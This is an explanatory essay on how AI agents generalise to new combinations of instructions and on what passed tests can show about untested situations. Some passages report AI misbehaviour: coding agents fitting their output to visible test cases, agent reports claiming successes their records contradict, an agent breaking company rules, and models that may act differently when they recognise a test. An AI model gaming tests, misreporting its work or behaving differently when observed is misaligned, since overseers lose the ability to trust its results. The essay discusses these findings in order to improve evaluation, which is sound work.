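After practising with six objects, the agent did worse than chance on new ones. When told to find something other than a certain object, it usually went to that object. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects it had practised with. A list of the other objects gets longer with every object added, while a rule for "not" stays the same size, which may be why practising with more objects helped. Accuracy in training fell as accuracy on new objects rose, so a developer who looked only at the training score would have picked the agent that did worst on new objects out of the three.

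The agent's viewpoint also made a difference. In a smaller experiment, agents practised putting three objects on the bed. They then succeeded with seven others 63% of the time in the 3D room, but only 40% in a flat grid seen from above. When the grid scrolled to keep the agent at the centre of its view, the figure rose to 60%. Each condition had only five agents, and their scores varied a lot. In another comparison, an agent that could walk around chose the right object in every test of new colour and shape combinations, while an almost identical network that saw only a still image was right 80% of the time. The moving agent saw each object from many angles, which works like extra training data.

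These results show that an ordinary network can learn to recombine verbs and objects if its experience is varied enough. This would probably be harder for a real robot, because lifting in this room took much the same movements whatever the object's shape.

### Negation from six instructions

In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) got agents to apply "not" to new objects after training with six objects rather than a hundred, in grid worlds seen from above. Their test separates following an instruction from moving around efficiently. Each map has two objects, one that earns a reward and one that brings a penalty. A *reliable* instruction points to the rewarded object and a *deceptive* one points to the penalised object, so an agent that follows instructions should earn far more from reliable ones.

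A standard image network trained with six objects scored 3.82 on reliable instructions with "not" and 3.81 on deceptive ones. An agent that wanders at random scores 1, so this one moved well but ignored the new instruction. León and colleagues then used a network whose image layers matched the grid, so that its internal picture had one cell for each square of the world. It scored 2.20 on reliable instructions and 0.44 on deceptive ones. This agent followed the instruction but scored lower on the reliable ones, so only the deceptive ones showed that it was better. Matching the layers to the grid helped even when their weights were random and untrained, which suggests that the layout itself made much of the difference.

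León and colleagues also tried Hill and colleagues' type of image network. It failed after training with six objects but handled "not" after training with 20, when they kept the version of each agent that did best on a separate set of objects. Hill and colleagues had not selected their agents this way, so part of the apparent need for 100 objects may come from training for too long.

The six-object result still depended on help from the designers. They knew the size of the grid squares and built the network around it. A separate program split long instructions, such as "get something different from iron, then get iron", into steps and gave the network one step at a time. In one of the two worlds, the instruction contained a picture of the object, which the agent could match without knowing the object's name. Built-in structure can therefore replace a good deal of varied experience if the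 designers know the structure in advance, but some settings, such as a kitchen, have no grid squares to build around.

### Practice with invented languages

Another option is to keep the network's design and train it to combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2023) did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on a long series of small learning problems instead of one large one. Each problem is a translation exercise in an invented language, with a few worked examples. Words change their meaning from one problem to the next, so the network can't rely on old meanings and has to work out the current ones and combine them.

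Baroni gives an example in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, written for ICREA, a Catalan research institution. If the network has already learned "twice" and is then given the new verb "to tiktok", it can immediately interpret "to tiktok twice". Earlier networks failed at this problem on SCAN's jump split.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Of the seven models they compared, only theirs was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Symbolic models were perfectly systematic but rigid, while other neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Devitt reported in New York University's account of the work that the network did as well as the human participants, sometimes better, and outperformed the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of the time.

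Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to guarantee systematic behaviour. With the 2023 network, any guarantee can come only from the training, so it extends only as far as the practice does. Willkomm and colleagues and Goodale and Mascarenhas later found failures just past that limit. The 2023 result is good evidence that a standard network can learn to recombine parts, but it doesn't show how broad the practice has to be.

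### Choosing the combinations

Training cannot include every combination. An instruction with three slots and ten possible values in each has 1,000 versions, and adding a fourth such slot makes 10,000. One way to choose which versions to train on is *pairwise coverage*, where every pair of values from two different slots occurs in at least one training example. Software testers use the same idea to choose test cases.

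Suppose a robot must put an object in a container and then press a coloured button, with three choices for each. That makes 27 instructions. To choose the training set, write the objects down the side and the containers along the top, and fill in the buttons so that every colour appears once in each row and once in each column:

| | box | tray | basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cup** | red | green | blue |
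| **book** | green | blue | red |
| **ball** | blue | red | green |

Each cell is one training instruction, such as "put the cup in the box and press red". The nine cells contain every pairing of object and container. Every object is also paired with every button, because each row has all three colours, and so is every container, because each column has all three too. The robot never trains on "cup, box, green", but it trains on the cup with the box, the cup with green, and the box with green. Covering every pair takes at least nine instructions, because there are nine pairs of object and container and each instruction contains only one.

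*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with four choices per slot, which gives 64 tasks and a training set of 16. A robot trained on those 16 succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on the 48 combinations it had never practised. A robot trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because the same number of demonstrations gave the robot more practice on each task.

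An agent can encounter every value in training and still fail on new combinations. Wang and colleagues also trained a robot on four tasks in which each object always came with the same container and the same button. It did well on those four but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts on the rest. The object alone predicted the container and button, just as the rack predicted the task in the imaginary kitchen. This problem does not show up in the training loss, a measure of error. In one comparison, robots trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks had nearly identical losses on those tasks, between 0.0065 and 0.0067, but success rates of 0.8%, 23.9% and 82.3% on new combinations.

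Wang and colleagues offer a formula for where the gap can come from:

|test loss − training loss| ≤ M × ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ )

In this bound, p is the training distribution and q is the test distribution. The instruction is l, lᵢ is one of its slots, and l₋ᵢ is the other slots. The robot observes z and takes action a. E is an average over the training distribution, and M is the largest possible loss. The double bars measure how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. The first term compares how often each value of a slot occurs, the second compares how often it occurs with each combination of values in the other slots, and the third compares the observations and actions that go with an instruction.

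The formula is useful for listing possible causes of failure, but it doesn't predict the result. Suppose that all 64 tasks are equally likely in the test. After training on the four matched tasks, the second term is 1.875. After training on the 16 tasks, each object has appeared with 4 of the 16 possible pairs of container and button, so the term is 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 1.5. This drop is small, given that performance rises from near-total failure to 78.2%. The evidence for pairwise coverage comes from the experiment, and the theory doesn't yet explain why such coverage works so well.

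In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues gave the four-task robot one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. The combinations were no longer strictly new, since the robot had seen each one once. But a robot trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse, so the four-task robot had probably already learned the movements but could not yet select them from the instruction.

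Pairs may not be enough when one part of an instruction changes the meaning of another, or when tasks are longer. In a second task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so where the first object could go depended on a later word. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many pairings of first object and second container those tasks included. With fewer pairings, the robot succeeded less often on new combinations and more often put both objects in the same container. A developer has to know about such a dependency to cover it in training.

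The method also needs testing on data that was not generated in simulation. When Wang and colleagues trained a robot on human demonstrations of 9 of 27 tasks, it succeeded 11.7% of the time on those tasks and 13.0% on new ones. The rates are similar, but success on the trained tasks was too low for the comparison to show much about how the robot handles new ones.

### More variety or more data

To test whether scale is enough, an experiment must separate the variety of the training data from its quantity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran such an experiment in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using image networks that had to name two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape. In the basic test, each property had three values, and training included six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy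 fell by 27 to 95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17%.

Training on more pictures of the same combinations barely helped. In a version with only three training combinations, Uselis and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 7,500 to 30,000, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. Adding more values and more combinations helped. Once training included over three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% in most datasets.

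The robot needed a quarter of the combinations rather than three-quarters, but it had an easier test. It had seen every pair in training and was tested only on new triples. When a combination has only two properties, covering every pair would mean training on every combination. Robots can have some success with new pairs too. In a simpler task with only an object and a container, the success of Wang and colleagues' robots levelled off after training on about 8 of the 16 combinations.

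Uselis and colleagues also found what changes inside a network that handles new combinations. It represents each picture as a list of numbers, and that list comes close to being a sum of one part for each property. If v stands for the representation, then

v(red circle) ≈ v(red square) + v(blue circle) − v(blue square)

so the network can place a red circle correctly without having seen one. They proved that if the sums are exact and the parts sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. The catch is that networks trained from scratch developed this structure strongly only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to predict.

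A network that has already trained on a huge, varied collection of data might already have the structure. Uselis and colleagues tested several such networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found that they partly did. These models did better than networks trained from scratch, and in every dataset the best of them identified at least one property with over 90% accuracy. None was reliable on everything, and all improved with more varied combinations. The models are small by current standards, so the result is evidence that broad training helps, but it doesn't show how much it can help.

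### What swapping parts can reach

A learner can handle some new combinations without any general rule, by noticing which parts are interchangeable. Suppose the training data give the same answer for "Anna's mother" and "Ben's teacher" in every context where both appear. The learner can then treat the phrases as equivalent, so once it learns where Anna's mother works, it can say where Ben's teacher works. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines *pattern matching* as this kind of generalisation. Two fragments are equivalent if swapping them never changes the answer in the training data, and if the data show this in at least k different contexts. A single context is weak evidence, since two people can have the same birthplace. The data's *coverage* is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from its training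 examples through chains of such swaps, which differs from pairwise coverage.

Chang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on two-step problems of the form t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). In the example, f₁ finds the person and f₂ answers the question about them. The functions were random tables, so the models had no other regularity to learn. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training lasted. Inside it, accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts, and one context was rarely enough.

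They also calculated that the number of training examples needed for full accuracy on new combinations of practised steps grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. For three-step problems the exponent was 2.58, or six times as many. Neither exponent changed appreciably between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Training the models to write out the intermediate steps lowered the three-step exponent to 1.76.

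Tasks in which the same symbol affected both steps remained difficult. Under normal training, the models did not reach full accuracy on them even with nearly every combination in the data, and writing out the steps only partly solved this. The robot that had to keep two objects apart faced a similar problem, because the second container mattered at both stages.

This is a strong argument that a larger model doesn't escape the limits of pattern matching, but it doesn't show that large models are confined to pattern matching, because real tasks, unlike a random table, have rules to discover. Chang and colleagues name two ways past the boundary: using a general property of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, and reusing the same operation in different positions.

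### Wider ranges and mixed constraints

Variety also helped when Pyatkin and colleagues trained language models to obey constraints on their answers. Training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with one. A maximum of five or six per prompt worked best, even though prompts contain at most three constraints in IFEval and two in IFBench.

They also varied the numbers in the constraints. A model might practise "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40 and then be tested on values from 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this always did worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the latter or better. So a developer who expects users to ask for short answers should not rely on practice with long ones, even though the rule is the same.

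Some skills did not need their own training. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained without any constraints on letter case, or on format, IFEval scores hardly changed. Scores fell the most when they left out constraints on length or keywords.

The training had a cost, as the scores of one eight-billion-parameter model show:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval (general answer quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
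| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With a second reward for quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about two points. The second reward restored most of the lost quality, but the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. That run may have been shorter, so the real trade-off could be milder.

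### Splitting a task into familiar pieces

An agent built on a language model also includes a *harness*, the code around the model that decides what text it receives and what happens to its output. Many harnesses feed the model the whole history of the task at every step, so on a long task the input eventually becomes unlike any in training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a *recursive language model*. It keeps the long text outside the model, which writes a program to cut up the text and call copies of the model on the pieces. Each call then looks familiar to the model, though the whole task may be new. For example, to count the complaints in 10,000 messages, the program could have copies label a few messages at a time and then add up the results.

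Zhang and colleagues trained a model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose along with the training scores. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved less on the long versions. Strategies also carried over between subjects, for instance from classifying questions to detecting spam.

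They carried over poorly to eight harder tests that needed different strategies, where the same training raised a stronger model's average only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each test and write artificial practice tasks with the same structure. A model trained on worked solutions to these tasks averaged 58.5. This method teaches a strategy efficiently, but someone has to know beforehand which strategies the agent will need.

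Another experiment shows that a model's success on single tasks can reveal little about how it handles combinations. Zhang and colleagues picked 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and gave it sequences of four. If the tasks didn't affect one another, it should have finished about 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴), or more because it had two attempts at each task. It finished 55.2%. Training it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself raised this to 77.5%, but a hint to do so, without the training, lowered it to 47.2%.

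Splitting a task can also remove information that a step needs. Wang and colleagues tested a robot that received only the current part of its instruction. The robot did well when the parts were independent. But when the first object had to avoid the second object's container, the part it received didn't identify that container, so no amount of training would have solved the problem.

### Recombining services

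Harnesses make a new task look familiar, whereas *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) exposes agents to new combinations during training. Coding agents built 448 simulated services for it, such as calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools between them. A typical training task links five services, so the agent has to carry information from one to the next. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five services from 448, though many would not make a sensible task.

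Yang and colleagues tested whether combining services in training mattered by training one copy of a model on 1,000 examples that each used a single service, and another on 1,000 that each combined several. On AutomationBench, a test of office work across several applications, the original model completed 10.33% of tasks, the copy trained on single services 12.83%, and the copy trained on combinations 33.33%. On a banking test, single-service training lowered the score slightly, from 10.65 to 9.62, while combined training raised it to 17.53. The combined tasks were also more complex, so practice with harder work may explain part of the difference.

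More combinations did not always bring further gains. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 examples left the AutomationBench score almost unchanged and lowered the score on SkillsBench, a test of using written skills, from 45.13 to 40.91.

### Is scale enough?

People who expect scale to solve the problem can point out that a large general model has trained on so much that few requests are new to it. GPT-6-Astra's skill at navigation and the rapid rise in IFBench scores partly support this view. Zhang and colleagues use "in-distribution" for any prompt that a language model can reasonably answer, whether or not the model trained on anything similar. If broad training makes nearly every piece of a task familiar, an agent may rarely need more than a good way to combine them.

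The number of possible combinations grows faster than the data. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occurred in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. Model size alone is also a poor predictor of performance. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a general Qwen model with 397 billion parameters completed 5.5% of AutomationBench, while a newer one with 27 billion completed 38.5%, more than the specially trained model in the comparison. The newer model's training must account for much of that difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

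Part of the disagreement is about what "scale" means. The controlled experiments support training on a wider range of situations, because wider data contain more combinations, but they count against relying on a larger model or more examples of the same combinations. Developers usually increase all of these together, so we can't tell from a large model's success which one was responsible. The experiments that can separate them mostly use small networks, because researchers can control all of the training data.

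The case for building in or teaching structure is weaker when developers don't know what tasks the agent will face. León and colleagues knew the grid, Wang and colleagues knew the slots, and Zhang and colleagues knew the tests they were preparing for. Someone preparing a household robot or an office assistant knows much less about what people will ask. Broad training requires less of this knowledge, but it usually leaves developers without a list of the combinations the agent has practised, so they can't easily tell which instructions are new to it.

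## What passed tests show about untested situations

A developer who can't list the combinations an agent has practised must still decide whether people should use it. The evidence is usually a set of test results, and the developer wants to get from there to a claim about use, such as "this assistant will mishandle fewer than one request in a hundred". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. So the developer has to say what counts as mishandling and which requests the claim covers. After that, the argument goes through four steps:

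| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The agent passed these tests. | The tests check what matters. |
| It would pass nearly all the tests that the tester could have drawn. | The draws were random and independent. |
| It will do as well when people use it. | Testing resembles use. |
| It will cope with situations that testing never includes. | The agent generalises systematically. |

Statistics can support the second step and, with some extra information, the third. They cannot support the fourth, which depends on how the agent works.

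### The rule of three

Suppose an agent passes all n of its tests. If it fails in a fraction p of the situations from which the tester draws, it passes each test with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

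(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). Three hundred tests without a failure give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure among 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

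The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

The derivation does not depend on how the agent works, so the bound holds for both the rule agent and the lookup agent. The bound is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent that fails on 1% of requests, independently each time, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred requests.

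### What counts as a separate test

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied this reasoning to 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a simulated phone company. The agent never broke a rule allowing at most one tool call per message. Counting all 456 runs gives an upper bound of 0.66% on its violation rate. But the runs came from only 114 tasks, each attempted four times, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Huang therefore counted tasks instead of runs, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

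Failures outside the laboratory cluster too. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test drivers or the software ended autonomous driving on public roads in California. For Waymo's cars, this seemed to happen slightly less often per mile over time. But the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and once Pan and colleagues accounted for that, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

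A passed test also shows only that the agent met the conditions the test checks. Another of the phone company's rules required the agent to look up a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and the agent complied in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one run, it looked up the usage twice, told the customer they had plenty of data left, and then sold them a $2 top-up anyway. The company also forbade the agent to restore a phone line after seeing that the line's contract had ended. The agent did this in 30 runs, and the benchmark, which judged mainly the outcome, marked 22 of them as successes.

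Huang expresses the problem as an inequality:

P(violation) ≤ P(failed outcome) + P(violation with a successful outcome)

More outcome tests can shrink the first term on the right, but the second term stays unknown until someone checks how the agent reached its outcomes.

### When use differs from testing

Let t(x) be the share of tests that involve situation x, u(x) its share of actual use, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then u(x) ≤ w × t(x) for every x, and

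failure rate in use = Σ u(x) f(x) ≤ w × Σ t(x) f(x) ≤ w × 3/n

Suppose an office assistant passes 300 tests, and requests involving two people's calendars make up 2% of the test distribution but 20% of use. Then w is 10, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. The actual rate could be that high. If the agent fails on half of the two-calendar requests and never on anything else, its failure rate is 1% in testing and 10% in use.

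If testing never samples a situation, t(x) is zero, so no value of w is large enough and there is no bound. The agent might fail every time in that situation. If such situations make up 5% of use, the bound on the overall failure rate stays at or above 5%, however many tests the agent passes.

The formula also applies to one person or group. If someone makes only the kind of request that accounts for 1% of the tests, w is 100 for them, and 300 clean tests give a bound of 100%, which is uninformative. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the hypothetical example of a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a detector that missed one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million would meet that requirement on average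 but fail it for dark-skinned people.

A tester who knows how common each kind of situation is can weight the test results to match. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94% accuracy, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and weighting either set of results by that ratio gives 90.7%.

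The correction requires some tests of every kind of situation. It also assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout each kind, which Wiesbrock calls a uniformity hypothesis. For an agent that follows instructions, this assumption is partly about systematic generalisation. A tester who groups all instructions of the form "lift the ..." assumes that the agent treats the objects alike. If the agent has instead memorised individual instructions, it may fail on one it hasn't practised, even if that instruction looks to the tester as easy as one it has.

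### Starting the agent halfway

Testers can also change the distribution by choosing where the agent starts. To check whether an agent could do a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, they may divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. In these tests, it is reassuring if the agent always fails.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed such a record from 2024, in which two Gemini models each failed ten times out of ten at all four milestones of a task. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, they asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

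An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row to finish. With B attempts and a small success rate p at each milestone, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p⁴. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is roughly (B × p)⁴/24. The same forty failures therefore support very different claims, depending on whether the agent will keep its progress in use.

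Both answers also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from a position it reached on its own than from one the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and none of the forty runs tests it.

### Sixty-four tests for 32,768 instructions

A robot in an office building takes instructions such as "fetch the parcel from the study and take it to Anna by the back stairs before noon". The instruction has five slots, for the object, room, person, route and deadline. If each slot has eight possible values, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 instructions, too many to try by hand.

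A tester can choose a few of the instructions by pairwise coverage, using a larger version of the grid for the cup, book and ball. The eight objects go down the side, the eight rooms go along the top, and each of the 64 cells holds a person, a route and a deadline. With eight values per slot, the grid can be filled so that every pair of values from two different slots occurs exactly once. There are ten ways to choose two slots and 64 pairs of values for each, which makes 640 pairs, and each of the 64 instructions contains ten of them.

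How much 64 passes show depends on what causes failures:

| What triggers the failure | Instructions affected | Chance that the 64 tests include one |
|---|---|---|
| one particular value | 4,096 | certain |
| two particular values together | 512 | certain |
| three together | 64 | 1 in 8 |
| four together | 8 | 1 in 64 |
| all five together | 1 | 1 in 512 |

Suppose no failure depends on three or more slots and the robot always responds to a given instruction in the same way. Then 64 passes show that all 32,768 instructions work. If any instruction failed, the cause would be one value or one pair of values in it. One of the 64 tests contains that value or pair, so that test would have failed too.

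The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. A robot might cope with any two of three conditions (a heavy parcel, the back stairs and the evening) and still drop the parcel when all three occur together. The 64 tests would miss seven out of eight failures of this kind.

The extreme case is a lookup agent, which follows only the instructions memorised in its table. It fails when the whole instruction is missing from the table, so the failure depends on all five slots. If the table contains only the 64 test instructions, the agent passes every test but may fail on the other 32,704 instructions, or 99.8% of them. An agent that passes all 64 tests could therefore have a failure rate of zero or of nearly 100%.

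The rule of three doesn't apply here because the tester chose these instructions deliberately rather than at random. If the tester had drawn 64 instructions independently at random, passing all of them would put the failure rate below 4.6%, or about 1,500 failing instructions. That is a much weaker claim than "everything works", but it would hold even for a lookup agent.

The robot's behaviour may also vary from one attempt to the next. Each pair occurs in only one test, so a pair that causes a failure half the time has an even chance of being missed. Repeating the 64 tests makes such a pair more likely to be caught, but it doesn't help with failures that depend on three slots. Covering every combination of values across three slots takes at least 512 tests.

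Software testers like pairwise coverage because one or two particular values are often enough to trigger a fault in an ordinary program. But people wrote those programs, and a trained network may not fail in the same way. Wiesbrock objects that a pairwise test set includes rare and common situations equally often, so its pass rate doesn't estimate the success rate in use. Pairwise tests are good at finding failures, while random tests drawn from the expected use are good at measuring how often failures happen, so a developer who can run both should keep the results separate.

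### Can a sample show that an agent has the rule?

Systematic generalisation may justify trusting an agent with untested instructions, but the evidence for it usually comes from passed tests on held-out combinations. Those tests are themselves only a sample, so the argument seems to rest on the kind of evidence it was meant to go beyond.

For the office robot's known slots and values, this isn't much of a problem. A tester can draw 300 instructions at random from those left out of training. If the robot passes them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of the held-out instructions, without knowing whether it uses a rule, a very large table or some mixture. This estimate weights every held-out instruction equally, so a developer would still have to allow for some being more common in use.

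The sceptic has a stronger case about new parts. If the company buys a ninth kind of object, the 300 passes give no bound on failures with it, because no instruction in the sample contained it. The tester could instead hold out some objects during training and try them afterwards, but the objects are then the independent draws, as the tasks were in Huang's calculation. If the robot handles eight new objects in a thousand instructions each, the evidence about new objects has n = 8, not 8,000. The exact form of the rule gives 1 − 0.05^(1/8), so the robot might still have trouble with up to 31% of new objects. Even this bound requires the eight to be a random sample of the objects that people will bring in later, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.

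Evidence about an agent's inner workings can help predict its behaviour in new situations in ways that a pass rate can't. When researchers blocked the direct route from words to movement inside the robot model π0.5, they learned why it failed when objects moved, which helps predict what it will do in other layouts. An agent that handles every object through the same mechanism has fewer separate ways to go wrong than one with a different mechanism for each object. Researchers observe mechanisms on a limited set of inputs, so this evidence is also a sample. But it still gives a reason to expect one agent to do better than another when both have passed all the same tests.

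### Agents that fit the visible cases

All these calculations assume that nobody has fitted the agent to the tests. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI developers can see some of the tests. They asked coding agents to create new agents, such as one that translates scientific papers, or to edit existing ones. For each of the ten creation tasks and ten editing tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two visible cases. It could submit several versions and get feedback on those two cases. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six held-out cases, some of which covered parts of the requirement that the visible cases left out.

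Among five coding agents, the best average score on the held-out cases was 19.1 out of 100 for creation and 31.6 for editing. In eleven creation runs, the new agent scored 90 or more at the end of development, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

One of them was supposed to answer business questions about databases. The model Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line program that searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases, such as "recognized net sales", and then ran queries it had prepared for those cases. Its final development score was 96. On the held-out cases, it stopped with an error message six times, five because it didn't recognise the request and once because it looked for a table that didn't exist. The program is essentially a lookup agent with two rows in its table, except that it stops when it finds no match.

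Two visible cases would be weak evidence even if the agent had not been fitted to them. If they had been drawn at random, two passes would rule out only failure rates above 78%. The gap in the creation tasks also has more than one cause, because the held-out cases were designed to go beyond the visible ones. Five other tasks help to separate the causes. In these, the coding agent had to improve an existing agent's benchmark score, and the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Fitting an agent to particular cases and then picking the version that does best on them can therefore inflate its score, even when the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases it meets in use.

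An agent can score low on held-out tests for reasons other than learning the wrong rule. In the creation tasks, 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers could trace crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing usable. Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried one editing task three times, and the resulting agents scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The newest models might do better than the five in the main comparison.

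Showing the coding agent more cases helped only up to a point. In two creation tasks, showing two cases instead of none raised the average held-out score by 34.3 and 29.3 points. With four cases, one average stayed about the same and the other fell by half. The coding agents' own reports were not a safe substitute for testing. Wang and colleagues found that 6 of 42 final reports on creation tasks claimed successes that the agent's records contradicted.

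### Models that suspect a test

Keeping cases hidden is less useful if a model can recognise them as tests. It may notice invented names, unusually tidy files or an out-of-date setting, and some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects such cues, its passes are evidence only about situations that look like tests, and no number of them can put a bound on its failure rate in situations that look real. Further training on artificial tasks may not help, because the model could learn to recognise more situations as tests without changing what it does elsewhere. Testers can make their cases more realistic or take them from records of actual use, although details such as dates and software versions may still reveal that a case is a test. A model that recognises tests does not necessarily behave worse in real use, but its test results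 are weaker evidence that it behaves well.

### Safety cases

Arguing from passed tests that a system is safe to use requires so many premises that someone needs to write them down. Safety engineers do this in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them later, and AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

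Feakins, Habli and Morgan think that safety cases for the most capable AI systems leave out much of the established practice. The argument that a system is safe to release tends to rest on final testing that found nothing wrong. In aviation, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. An equivalent case for an agent would include evidence about its training, such as which combinations the training covered and which it left out, along with the final scores.

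According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 framework for robots and other agents with a body, the main claim of a safety case should state the versions of the system and the model, the range of tasks, the body and tools, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk. The developer should also state which changes would require a new assessment. A reader can then check whether the tests came from the range of tasks that the claim covers.

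### Limiting where the system works

A developer can make the claim easier to defend by limiting it to an *operational design domain*, the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in daylight without snow. In terms of the earlier formula, the domain excludes situations that testing never draws, provided the car stays within it.

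Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea from cars to general AI models, arguing that such models have too many possible applications for their risk to be tractable to assess without defined operating conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents and includes permission in the domain as well as physical conditions. For example, a hospital robot may be able to get through a crowded corridor but not be permitted to at certain hours. Once an agent leaves its domain, all guarantees that depended on the domain lapse. In transport, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes keeping agents within such limits and leaving fast, safety-critical control to verified specialist systems.

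These limits work only if something enforces them, and developers often combine them with referral to people.

### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers have a standard for failures that nobody anticipated, ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, published in 2022. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

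ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. For known hazardous situations, developers can run tests, improve the design or restrict the operational design domain. They can't write a test for a hazard they don't know about, so they look for new hazards through long drives, varied simulations and expert analysis. The aim is to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, since no one can show that the list of hazards is complete.

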